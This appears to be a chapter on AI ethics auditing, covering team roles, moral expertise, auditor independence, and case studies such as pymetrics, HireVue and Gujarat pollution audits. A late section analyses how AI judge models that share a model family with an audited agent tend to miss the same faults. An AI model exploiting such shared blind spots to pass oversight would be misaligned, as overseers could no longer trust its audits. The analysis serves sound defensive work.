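A description might read, "Of the people who did not reoffend, the tool flagged 8.6% in group A and 2.2% in group B, and equalising these rates would have the following drawbacks." To support it, auditors need reliable counts for each group, an explanation of how the outcomes were recorded, tests of the alternatives, and enough cases. If the samples were a tenth of the size, with 6 false flags among 70 people and 2 among 90, the gap could easily be due to chance. Kleinberg and colleagues describe the conflict and explicitly decline to recommend how to handle it. But a description can still mislead by omission, for instance if it mentions only that 80% of flags were correct in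 both groups.

An argument for a particular trade-off adds moral premises and evidence about consequences to the description. For example, the auditors might argue that the county should raise the threshold because a false flag keeps people in jail for weeks and most of the additional missed offences would be minor. They would need evidence for both claims and would have to justify the change to the victims of those offences. They should keep the argument separate from the description so that readers who reject a premise can still use the figures.

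To give a verdict such as "The tool fails", auditors need a criterion with a pass mark, preferably fixed before they see the results. They also need the authority to give that verdict and a reason why the criterion applies to this auditee, such as a law, the auditee's own promise or a moral argument that withstands the main objections. Vetter and colleagues say that Z-Inspection takes no position on rival theories of justice, which makes it better suited to raising issues and giving advice than to settling conflicts like this one.

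Auditors can reach some verdicts without ranking the values. For example, they might test another tool that costs the same, wrongly flags fewer people in both groups and misses no more reoffenders in either. They can then criticise the auditee for keeping the old tool without deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

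## What philosophers, engineers and others contribute

Judging how an AI system handles a trade-off requires counting its errors, knowing how they affect people, and telling good arguments for accepting them from bad ones. Few people can do all three, so ethics auditors usually work in teams. The members have to agree on what they are looking for and when they have finished.

### A philosopher's account of one audit

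James Brusseau, who teaches philosophy at Pace University in New York, gives an unusually frank account of such a team in *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (2020). A German company had invited the team to evaluate a device, already in use, that analyses electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for signs of approaching coronary disease. A nondisclosure agreement keeps Brusseau from describing the device in detail. The evaluation was an early use of Z-Inspection, the procedure also used in the Copenhagen assessment.

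The team had several philosophers, AI engineers and doctors. Brusseau found that eight to twelve people worked well in online meetings. He calls the study "wholly independent" because nobody from the company joined the team. However, Vetter and colleagues count it among the assessments that the group made with the systems' owners, so the study may have been less independent than he suggests.

The members tried the device themselves instead of relying on a written description. It showed either green or red. A description such as "reports a positive or negative finding" would have given them the same information, but seeing the colours made them think about what a patient would do next. They wondered whether someone with a green result might start eating Doritos for dinner, and whether someone with a red one should hurry through the things they want to do before they die. Most patients' risk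 lies between the extremes. If red began at a 30% risk, for example, patients at 31% and at 90% would get the same result. The company added a yellow result, but Brusseau leaves open whether this helped or made the confusion worse.

The colours might also undermine patients' autonomy. A warning is supposed to help patients direct their own lives, but an active person who receives an uncertain warning may give up more because of it than they would have lost to the disease.

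The team lost hours by changing the list of ethical principles it used. For example, the members noticed that a cheap, convenient test leads patients to ask for further tests, which use money that might otherwise go to schools or parks. They first analysed this as a matter of beneficence, or doing good. Then they adopted a different list, in which justice filled a similar role, and had to redo the discussion. Later they switched again and finally settled on the EU guidelines, partly because the principle of preventing harm fits traditional medical ethics.

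Brusseau advises teams to choose the principles first and keep them. He admits that this is a catch-22, since a team cannot know which principles suit a system until it has tried them. By his account, the principles also determine what can count as an ethical issue, so a poor early choice could hide a problem for the whole audit. The Copenhagen team reduced this risk by having members write down their concerns in ordinary words before matching them to the guidelines.

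In the worst meeting, Brusseau explained dignity with Kant's example of executing prisoners, as he does in his classes. The call turned into emotional appeals to abolish capital punishment and then into what he describes as a "stilted and fruitless hour". A doctor later held up the group in a similar way with a long monologue on the difference between patients with no symptoms and those with negligible ones. Brusseau learned to drop a philosophical truth if it would not affect any later decision by the company.

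That test helps end digressions, but it also excludes points that are unlikely to change what the company does. If the auditors concluded that nobody should sell the device, the company would probably ignore them, but patients and regulators would want to know. It would be safer to ask whether a point could change a finding or a recommendation.

By this stage the group could not stop. One philosopher had compiled a list of issues, two meetings had expanded it, the other philosopher had merged and reorganised it, and another round of calls had still produced no firm conclusions. The solution was a short form, or rubric. For each issue, every member separately

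1. described the problem in their own words,
2. chose the principle in the EU guidelines that fitted it best, then a requirement and a sub-requirement,
3. named the tension between values that it involved.

In one of his own entries, Brusseau wrote that the algorithm's opacity makes it unclear who is accountable for a diagnosis. He filed it under fairness, accountability and auditability, and described the tension as one between accuracy and explainability. Once everyone had filled in the form, the members could easily compare their answers and soon agreed on a final list. Brusseau likens checklists in ethics to painting by numbers and concedes that the form lost some nuance, but he thinks the discussion would never have ended without it. After more assessments, Vetter and colleagues simplified the second step. They found the four principles too coarse and the sub-requirements too numerous,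 so they now match issues to the seven requirements in between.

The members agreed on how to classify the issues, which is easier than agreeing on what to do about them. Two people could both classify false alarms under "prevention of harm" even if one wanted a higher threshold and the other a lower one.

Brusseau thinks an ethics evaluation is valuable mainly because it raises questions that have no settled answer. He expects companies to fix many other problems anyway, because a device that works for more people sells better. This seems too optimistic about small groups of patients, since Brusseau himself mentions that a company might calculate that training its system for an unusual population is not worth the expense. He does not report whether the company changed anything because of the evaluation.

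### What each member does

Vetter and colleagues sort the members of an assessment team by role. The table combines their list with examples from other audits. The blind spots in the last column are a reasoned guess based on how audits have gone wrong, because nobody has measured them.

| Role | Tasks | Materials | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethicist | Show why a problem is an ethical one; identify conflicts between values | Principles, lists of known tensions, colleagues' reports | Distinctions that change no finding |
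| Engineer | Check the data, the model and how its developers tested it | Code, data, test results | Harms that nobody has a number for |
| Specialist in the field of use | Check that the system addresses the right problem and gives sensible outputs | Case records, professional guidelines | Assumptions that the whole profession shares |
| Lawyer | Warn of liability, privacy and discrimination problems | Laws, contracts, data protection records | Conduct that is legal but objectionable |
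| User | Explain how people really work with the system | The system itself, daily experience | Effects on people whom users never meet |
| Affected person | Explain what a decision does to someone's life | Letters, decisions, personal experience | Patterns visible only across many cases |
| Coordinator | Run meetings, track evidence, write the report | Minutes, logs, the list of issues | Minority concerns that disappear when lists are merged |

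The heart device shows how these roles depend on one another. The group worked from practice towards theory when a doctor explained that a sensitive test can still frighten many healthy people, and the members then discussed how to weigh this anxiety against the heart attacks the device might prevent. They also worked from theory towards practice, taking the idea of solidarity from the EU guidelines and asking whom the device might leave behind. Its training data came from a limited area and did not always record patients' sex or race. The members therefore asked whether well-represented patients should wait for the device until its makers had checked that it worked for everyone else. On a strict view of solidarity, these patients should wait, but on a more flexible view they could use the device as long as the makers were collecting the missing data.

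A team can also lack a role without noticing. Vetter and colleagues report that their past teams had no experts on human behaviour, how people interact with machines, or interface design, although many of the issues they found concerned these subjects. In Copenhagen, for instance, the team had to guess why dispatchers did not act on alerts. The group also skipped code reviews and security tests because too few qualified people were available.

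### How many people

Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members. Their model team has 15:

- 1 team lead
- 1 rapporteur, who takes minutes and organises information
- 2 of the system's owners
- 3 specialists in the field of use
- 3 technical experts
- 1 representative of the users
- 2 ethicists
- 2 lawyers

Vetter and colleagues set a lower limit because a very small team will lack some kinds of expertise. They also want more than one specialist from the same field, since doctors who treat different populations notice different gaps. The upper limit keeps communication manageable. A team of 15 has 105 pairs of people who might need to talk to each other, and a team of 40 has 780. Teams of around 20 could work as a single group, but the much larger Brescia team could not. Vetter and colleagues advise adding members late only if the team discovers that it lacks essential knowledge, because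 late additions can unbalance the discussion.

These numbers are probably best treated as a sensible starting point, because they come from experience with five systems and nobody has compared teams of different sizes on the same system.

The more serious problem is that the model team has two people to speak for the system's owners but no affected person to speak for patients, even though Vetter and colleagues list affected people as a separate role and propose a working group for them. They also describe their own record inconsistently. In one place they write that patient representatives filled this role in their healthcare assessments, and in another that future healthcare assessments would probably benefit from including patient representatives.

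### Whether philosophers are moral experts

Two of the 15 members are ethicists, and it is tempting to leave the ethical verdict to them, just as the team leaves the error rates to its engineers. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Some answers to the ethical questions in an audit are better than others.
2. Moral philosophers are more likely than other people to reach the better answers.
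3. Whoever is most likely to reach the better answers should make the judgement.

Auditors can hardly reject the first premise, that some ethical answers are better than others, because their criticisms would then express only their own tastes. Philosophers' disagreement is a common objection to this premise, but engineers and doctors also disagree about hard cases, and no one concludes that all their answers are equally good. In his 2011 paper *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts*, the British philosopher David Archard also rejects such disagreement as a reason to doubt moral expertise.

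The classic defence of the second premise is Peter Singer's short 1972 paper *Moral Experts*. Singer argues that moral philosophers are trained to spot bad arguments, understand moral concepts well, and have time to gather facts and think about moral problems while other people are busy with their own jobs. He thinks it would be surprising if these advantages did not lead them to sound conclusions more often. Archard replies that philosophers build and test their theories on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and live by. Philosophers would reject a theory that implied torturing children for fun was acceptable, for example. On this view, they can organise and extend everyone's moral knowledge but have no separate source of it.

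Experiments have tested part of the second premise. If philosophers are better judges, irrelevant details should influence them less. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman varied the order in which people read moral dilemmas. They compared professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities, as Schwitzgebel explains in the blog post *Instability of Philosophers' Judgments* (2011). Schwitzgebel and Cushman report in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that order affected all three groups by similar amounts.

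A second study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers a better chance to do well. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group simply answered the questions. The other half had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each one and was told to consider opposing arguments and other ways of describing the case.

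In some questions, participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One would save 200 of them for certain. The other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and would otherwise save nobody, so both would save 200 people on average. Some participants read how many people would "be saved" and others read how many would "die", although the outcomes were the same. A similar question was about a nuclear accident. The table combines results from the disease and accident questions and shows how many participants chose the gamble in the first such question they saw.

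| Wording | Philosophers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People "die" | 79% | 83% |
| People "are saved" | 32% | 43% |
| Difference | 47 points | 40 points |

The wording thus affected philosophers at least as much as other people. The difference between the two groups' shifts was not statistically significant.

Participants also rated versions of the trolley problem. In one, a person diverts a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In the other, the person saves the five by pushing or dropping someone into its path. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two actions as equally good or bad if they read about the diversion first, and 56% did if they read about it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. There were only 99 specialists, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against reading much into the difference between them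 and their colleagues. But they found no sign that expertise, familiarity with the problem or a stable prior opinion made anyone less susceptible to these effects. The instructions to reflect roughly doubled the time people took but did not reduce the effects either.

A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, is slightly more favourable to philosophers. It tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of misleading wording, following a plan registered in advance. Overall, wording influenced both groups, and the difference between them was not significant. In one scenario, about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman, switching between "saved" and "killed" significantly affected only the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage, but in the discussion below their post they concede that the result would not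 be significant if they corrected for testing several effects.

These experiments count against the idea that philosophers have especially reliable reactions to cases. They do not refute Singer, who was thinking of people with ample time to collect information and work through arguments. Considering an imaginary boxcar for a minute or two is very different from conducting an audit that lasts months. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research that fits Singer's view. Philosophers did unusually well on mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments and evidence than schoolteachers and some other groups. Philosophers may therefore be better at examining arguments without being better at judging cases quickly.

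The third premise fails even if the second is true. Archard argues that the values of autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want other people to defer to them. If a hospital's software ranks a patient low, she has a claim to reasons she can assess for herself, and the approval of two philosophers is not such a reason. Deference also creates a practical problem, because moral philosophers hold very different views. A company that wanted a favourable verdict could look for a philosopher whose theory supported one, just as a company engaged in ethics shopping looks for principles that suit it.

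### Clarifying concepts and testing arguments

Philosophers can instead take a more modest role, in which they clarify concepts and test arguments while the whole team, or a body with public authority, makes the judgement. The heart device provides an example. Its maker told the team that the device improves patients' quality of life. The reasoning behind such a claim might be:

1. The device warns people of heart disease earlier than they would otherwise find out.
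2. People who find out earlier receive treatment earlier.
3. Earlier treatment helps them live longer.
4. Therefore, the device improves their quality of life.

A philosopher would notice that the premises are about the length of life and the conclusion is about its quality. The argument needs a further premise, that the extra years outweigh any loss in quality of life caused by the warnings, including for healthy people who receive a false alarm. The philosopher does not know whether this is true. Doctors can estimate how much longer patients live, engineers can count the false alarms, and patients can describe how a red result affected their daily lives. The team must still decide how to weigh the extra years against these effects.

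Anyone can check whether a premise is missing, so nobody has to defer to the philosopher in this role. The role also fits what Vetter and colleagues ask ethicists to do, which is to help the other members recognise ethical problems and guide them towards possible solutions. Philosophers can do similar work in other methods. For example, someone has to define the interests in a relevancy matrix clearly enough for two people to fill in the same cell.

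Even the modest role carries a risk, because people who are good at arguments are also good at finding arguments for what they already believe. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether it is morally better or worse to harm someone face to face. The cases participants had just read should not have affected their answers, but 32% of philosophers answered "better" after reading about someone dropping a person with a lever, compared with 22% after reading about someone pushing a person by hand. The cases had no detectable effect on the other participants' answers. The evidence is mixed, though, since the 2012 study found that the order of cases changed philosophers' support for another principle and the second study did not.

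Teams can guard against this with little effort. They can describe every result in terms of both successes and failures, such as "the software recognises 85 of 100 cardiac arrests" and "it misses 15", and have different groups discuss the cases in different orders. If the conclusions change, the team should not yet rely on them. Members can also write down their views before the philosopher speaks.

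### Algorithm Audit's commissions

The Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit convenes commissions of people with different expertise to give reasoned advice on ethical questions about real algorithms. It calls the resulting body of advice "algoprudence", by analogy with jurisprudence. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Arien Voogt from Algorithm Audit*, members of the foundation argue that technical standards alone cannot settle where acceptable differentiation ends and discrimination begins. They want stakeholder panels to be mandatory whenever someone assesses an AI system for bias, because they think technical experts and private auditors should not define responsible AI on their own.

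The foundation also does technical work, and Algorithm Audit (2023) lists a bias-scanning tool and methods for producing synthetic data among its activities. Parie also stresses the division of responsibility within an organisation, saying in SIDN's *Fair algorithms* that the foundation looks at who decides when to use an algorithm and who checks that it is fair.

The foundation's best-known work concerns DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. People suspected that an algorithm at the agency was profiling students of non-European migration background. The researcher who led the quantitative work recounts in *Policy work* that the education minister apologised for the algorithm on the basis of the foundation's first report. For a second report, the team used data from the national statistics office to investigate where the prejudice came from. This was a statistical investigation rather than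 advice from a commission. An invented case of the same kind shows what a commission could add.

Suppose an agency pays larger grants to students who live away from home. To catch false claims, it sends inspectors to everyone who has registered an address within five kilometres of their parents.

| | With a migration background | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the larger grant | 2,000 | 8,000 |
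| Live within 5 km of their parents | 600 | 800 |
| Chance of a visit | 30% | 10% |

The inspectors make 1,400 visits and find 70 false claims, or 5%. The agency concludes that its rule works. A statistician on the commission would object that nobody knows how many false claims there are among the other 8,600 students. If visits to a random sample of them also turned up 5%, distance would be useless as a warning sign, and the rule would triple one group's chance of a visit without finding more false claims than random visits would. The commission could then reject the rule without debating values.

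If only 1% of the random visits found a false claim, visits chosen by the rule would find five times as many per visit, and the commission would have a real conflict to resolve. A lawyer would ask whether the agency could achieve its aim while disadvantaging the group less. A student might describe an inspector questioning the neighbours. The agency's representative would explain what random visits cost, and an ethicist might ask why honest students should face more suspicion because of where their parents live. The commission might advise the agency to keep distance as one criterion, send a letter before any visit, choose half of the visits at random, and publish the results for both groups each year.

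The reasons matter more than the advice itself because they let others apply it to similar cases, which is the main advantage over a checklist. An agency that checks housing benefits, for example, could see that the advice depended on the fivefold difference and measure its own. The analogy with case law is limited, however, because a court can enforce its judgments and a higher court can correct them. An advisory commission has to rely on the quality of its reasons, and its conclusions may depend on who its members were.

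### Who takes part in commercial audits

Companies that buy or run ethics audits seldom involve such a wide range of people. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 auditors from 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies, and five did the work internally. The researchers had contacted 100 people found through LinkedIn, company websites and their own networks. Each interview took about 45 minutes, and two researchers coded the transcripts under 96 headings.

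The auditors negotiated the scope with each client, and an audit could take from a few weeks to more than a year. Ten organisations audited governance, five audited algorithms, four did both and four sold software for assessments. Most audits focused on bias, privacy and explainability and neglected less technical principles. The auditors mainly looked for risks and tested models. Regulation was the most common motive for having an audit, followed by reputation, and clients often wanted whatever they expected regulators to require.

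The auditors mostly talked to data scientists, engineers, executives, and risk and legal staff. They were much less likely to involve the general public or vulnerable groups, and they approached such people themselves in only a few cases. Even within a company, getting people to cooperate was difficult. One auditor considered it a success to have got data scientists to explain their work in terms that managers and compliance staff could follow.

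Many of the auditors had no specific measure of success, and some had never considered the question. When pressed, they mentioned smaller differences between groups, better accuracy, a finished report, or a client that had adopted their recommendations. Some of these measures can be met even if nobody reads the report or the model still does something it should not.

Almost every audit produced a technical report, but nearly all of these reports were for the client's own use. Publication was mostly hypothetical, and the auditors did not control it. Outsiders therefore have little chance of finding out what such an audit examined, and even less of judging how good it was.

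Schiff and colleagues see all this as a stage in the development of a young field, in which auditors also do useful work by interpreting vague rules and persuading clients to keep basic records of their data and models. They may be right, but things may have changed since the interviews, which took place before the release of ChatGPT and the EU's adoption of its AI Act. The interviews also cover almost only the private sector, so they provide little evidence about auditors like Algorithm Audit, and they rely on auditors' own accounts of their work rather than direct observation.

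*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), an interview study of 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at technology companies in the United States, suggests that better regulation alone might not broaden these audits much. These employees had little authority over products, so they got changes made by presenting ethical problems as matters of compliance or product quality. This worked for some problems, such as a model that performs badly for one group of customers, but was much less effective for concerns about practices that were neither illegal nor bad for the product. An employee who thinks the company should not build a tool at all would find it hard to make the case in those terms. Adding a philosopher to such a team would not help much unless someone were required to answer the philosopher's questions.

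### What to leave to AI assistants

Auditors have begun to use AI systems for part of this work. For example, the Brescia team used a program to group similar issues. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested more extensive AI help with 71 university students, most of whom had never done such work. The students looked for harmful or misleading answers from a shopping chatbot, once on their own and once with AI assistants that suggested questions to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted the reports.

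With the assistants, the students tried a wider range of approaches and recorded failures more than three times as often. But it is unclear how many more real failures they found, because the students themselves judged what counted as a failure, usually after seeing the assistant's assessment. They nearly always agreed with its classification of the failure, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports, and some noticed that they had begun to imitate the suggested questions.

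The students had only 12 minutes per round and little at stake, so professional auditors might be more careful. A more accurate assistant would make fewer mistakes but also give people less reason to check its work.

Park and colleagues deliberately left two tasks entirely to people: reading the chatbot's answers to decide what to try next, and deciding which findings matter. Their results suggest that people should also judge whether an answer is harmful before they see the assistant's assessment. In an ethics audit, people should probably write the first list of concerns themselves, since a suggested list could narrow their thinking in the same way. A lawyer, a nurse and a patient who all start from the same AI draft may end up with the same blind spots, and the team would lose much of the benefit of having all three. Assistants are better suited to proposing further tests once that list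 exists, and to sorting large numbers of reports.

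## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor's independence depends on several separate powers, which different people can hold, so an auditor can be independent in some respects and not in others. Even a well-chosen audit team can produce a misleading report if the auditee decides what the team sees, and an auditee that controls publication can withhold the report.

### Five powers over an audit

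The table shows the usual arrangement for four kinds of auditor: who appoints the auditor, who pays, who controls access to the system and its records, who decides whether to publish the findings, and who can end the work.

| Power | Internal team | Hired consultancy | Unpaid academics | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoints | The auditee's managers or board | The auditee | The academics themselves | The state |
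| Pays | The auditee, through salaries | The auditee, through a fee | A university or research funder | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy |
| Controls access | The auditee, usually generously | The auditee, within the contract | The auditee, beyond what any customer can see | The regulator, as far as the law allows |
| Decides on publication | The auditee | Whoever the contract names | The academics | The regulator, within secrecy laws |
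| Can end the work | The auditee's managers | Usually either side | The academics, though the auditee may close their accounts | The regulator, its ministers or a court |

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor, for example through a levy that a regulator spends on auditors. It can also pick an auditor whom a foundation funds. Letting the company choose is probably more dangerous than letting it pay, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please whoever awards it, even if the money comes from someone else.

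All four face pressure. Academics need publishable results, and a finding that a tool works as advertised is harder to publish than one that reveals a scandal. A regulator can demand documents, but politicians set its budget, and its staff may hope to work for the industry later.

An audit of the hiring company HireVue shows why publication matters. HireVue hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, to examine one of its assessments. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA judged the assessment from documents, without analysing HireVue's data or models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. Caveats in the report would have had little effect, because few people could read it.

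### The pymetrics audit

The best-documented attempt to divide these powers by contract is an audit of pymetrics, an American company that screens job applicants. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of the employer's successful staff. The company promised that every model it released met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on discrimination in hiring. Under this rule, if the highest pass rate of any group is 50%, every other group's should be at least 40%. The ratio between the two pass rates, here 0.8, is called the impact ratio.

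Computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston tested this promise in summer 2020. They published the results in 2021 in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), with four pymetrics employees as co-authors. They also put the contract and budget online, which auditors rarely do.

Under its contract with Northeastern University, pymetrics paid the university $104,465 in three instalments, the last due within 30 days of the project's planned end on 31 July. The auditors had 60 days after that date to deliver their report. They say they received all the money before they handed over their findings, so pymetrics could not withhold payment if it disliked the result. They had considered working unpaid, but feared setting a precedent that would shut out auditors without other income and exploit graduate students.

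pymetrics had 30 days to check any publication for trade secrets and patentable inventions, but could not otherwise edit it or limit its circulation. If the findings were bad, the company could start fixing the problems and have its fixes described in the report. The auditors' own account, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, omits the section on how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request. The university also had to delete the company's data within 24 hours of the project's end, so the auditors could not return to it if someone later questioned their results.

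Either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Because the project was to last only about four months, a notice sent after 2 May would have expired after the work was over. This made it harder for pymetrics to end an audit that was going badly. Other auditors could get the same protection by combining a short audit with a long notice period.

The auditors asked five questions:

| Question | Finding |
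|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Yes, for two gender and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or gender as inputs? | No, only the later fairness tests do |
| Can a client get a biased model past the tests by supplying skewed data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Are there safeguards against careless or dishonest staff? | Yes, a long checklist and review by a second data scientist |
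| Do assumptions made in preparing the data distort the tests? | Missing data differed between groups, but this did not change whether the model passed |

Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they had stated.

In the open letter mentioned earlier, researchers objected to pymetrics advertising the study as a third-party audit. The objection had merit, because pymetrics had agreed to the choice of auditors, paid them and supplied the evidence. According to the joint paper, the company's employees did not write or change the methods or results, and the separate report lists only the four Northeastern researchers as authors. Still, readers who see auditor and auditee as coauthors of the joint paper will wonder whether the audit was independent.

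Brookings judged this audit more favorably, finding it far more thorough and open than HireVue's. It suggested that the academics could be thorough because they had other means of support, but noted that they had published no specific bias statistics for finished models. It also advises auditors not to assume good faith, whereas Wilson and colleagues say that they did. pymetrics drew the sample of past projects and ran the virtual machine on which the auditors worked. After finishing their analysis, the auditors watched a data scientist build and release a model, to guard against a staged version of the process.

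The auditors also tried to keep their tests secret, with mixed success. The work plan attached to the contract described feeding the system training data from a group of only white men, which is close to the attack they later attempted.

The auditors' most important concession was to limit the audit's scope. Before starting, they agreed not to question the four-fifths rule, the choice of groups, or the absence of tests for combined groups such as Black women. They did not assess whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, because as computer scientists they did not feel able to judge that. They also did not examine the company's yearly checks on models already in use.

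*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows what the last omission could hide. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened between December 2018 and December 2022, under an agreement that gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But US guidelines apply to each job separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.62% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a gap too large to attribute to chance. About a quarter of all applications by Black applicants went to positions with an adverse impact.

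The audit may still have been correct. The auditors had checked tests that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. Those tests used a balanced group of people who had played the games earlier, and the auditors warned that this group might differ from a job's real applicants. Better terms of payment or publication would not have revealed the problem, but permission to examine the real applicants for each job might have. An auditor negotiating an independent contract should therefore bargain at least as hard over which questions the audit will cover as over the fee.

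### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measure the plants' emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial of a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

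The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 at random for the new system, and the others went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

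Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, so the auditors had apparently invented numbers without varying them much. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings.

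The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment or central payment and how much came from the knowledge that someone might repeat the measurement. A reformer who copied only the central fund might see much less improvement.

Some parts of the system carry over to ethics audits better than others. Random assignment and central payment don't require agreement on the right answer. An agency could draw auditors by lot for a hiring tool as easily as for a dye factory, provided that everyone in the draw was competent. For a heart device, the draw would have to be limited to teams with a cardiologist.

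Repeat measurements work for the factual parts of an ethics audit. A second team could recalculate an impact ratio that the first team reported as 0.81, suspiciously close to the limit, or check whether the company answered its last 50 appeals. Repeat measurements work poorly for moral questions, such as whether a hospital may use cost as a stand-in for medical need. If a second team disagrees about that, the first may be corrupt, or the two may weigh the arguments differently.

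Paying auditors for accuracy transfers least well to ethics audits. These audits have no true value to compare findings with, so the fund would have to reward auditors for agreeing with the second team, and they would soon learn to give whatever answer most people expect.

The pressure to please a client may be stronger when auditors make ethical judgments than when they measure emissions. An ethics auditor can please a client by describing a serious problem as "an area for further reflection", without having to report a false number as a pollution auditor would. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI auditors, so the size of the effect among them is unknown.

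### When auditor and auditee share a model

Gujarat's auditors were people with their own instruments, but auditors of AI increasingly use AI models to read logs or judge a chatbot's answers. Such a model may come from the same family as the one it judges, so an auditor could be financially independent of the auditee and still miss its model's errors. For example, a chatbot whose training text contained an outdated rule might wrongly tell a tenant that she cannot appeal against an eviction. A judge model that learned from the same text may well mark the answer as correct.

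In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. They designed the scale for AI agents, which use tools and act with little supervision.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What auditor and auditee share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The system itself |
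| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but different model versions | The company that runs the system or the model's provider |
| 2 | An outside organisation that the auditee hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Nobody, once an outside witness has logged the record |
| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No component that learned from data | Nobody, before or after logging, unless the secure hardware fails |

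The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A regulator's own auditor who relied on the auditee's model and on the system's account of itself would score 3, 0 and 0, for an overall grade of 0. If a company withholds details of its model, the auditor can score at most 1 on the second axis, because an unknown overlap does not count as independence.

A short calculation shows why sharing a model matters. Suppose the system misses 10% of faults and the auditor also misses 10%. The chance that both miss a given fault is

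P(both miss) = a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If one party's misses reveal nothing about the other's, ρ is 0 and the chance is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.09, and the chance rises to 5.5%. If both always miss the same faults, ρ is 1 and the chance is 10%, so the auditor adds nothing.

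Out of 1,000 faults, the system would miss 100. An auditor whose misses were independent of the system's would catch 90 of those, while one whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the system's would catch only 45. Both auditors would catch 90% of all 1,000 faults, so testing them on the full set would not show which one tends to miss the same faults as the system.

Adding auditors of the same kind helps less than adding independent ones. If every pair of auditors has correlation ρ, the average verdict of n auditors carries as much information as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent auditors. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. The formula describes average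 verdicts, though. The chance that every auditor misses the same fault may keep falling as the panel grows, but data on pairs of auditors are not enough to determine whether it does.

They also calculate what their scheme implies for audits of an invoice-checking agent. In the worst case among four types of fault, an outside firm that uses the auditee's model family would find and report 8.9% of the faults the agent had missed. An internal team with different models and tamper-proof records would find and report 51.6%. These figures are illustrative, not measured, because they depend on assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds. The tamper-proof records contribute to the difference, but the comparison illustrates why an outside auditor is not always the more independent choice.

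The scale works least well for human auditors. A person shares no software with a chatbot, but auditors recruited from the developers' old university department may share the developers' assumptions about what matters. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that even reviewers with nothing in common can miss the same difficult cases. For ethical questions this is the more common danger, and the only apparent remedy is to recruit people with different backgrounds.

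### Remedies and their costs

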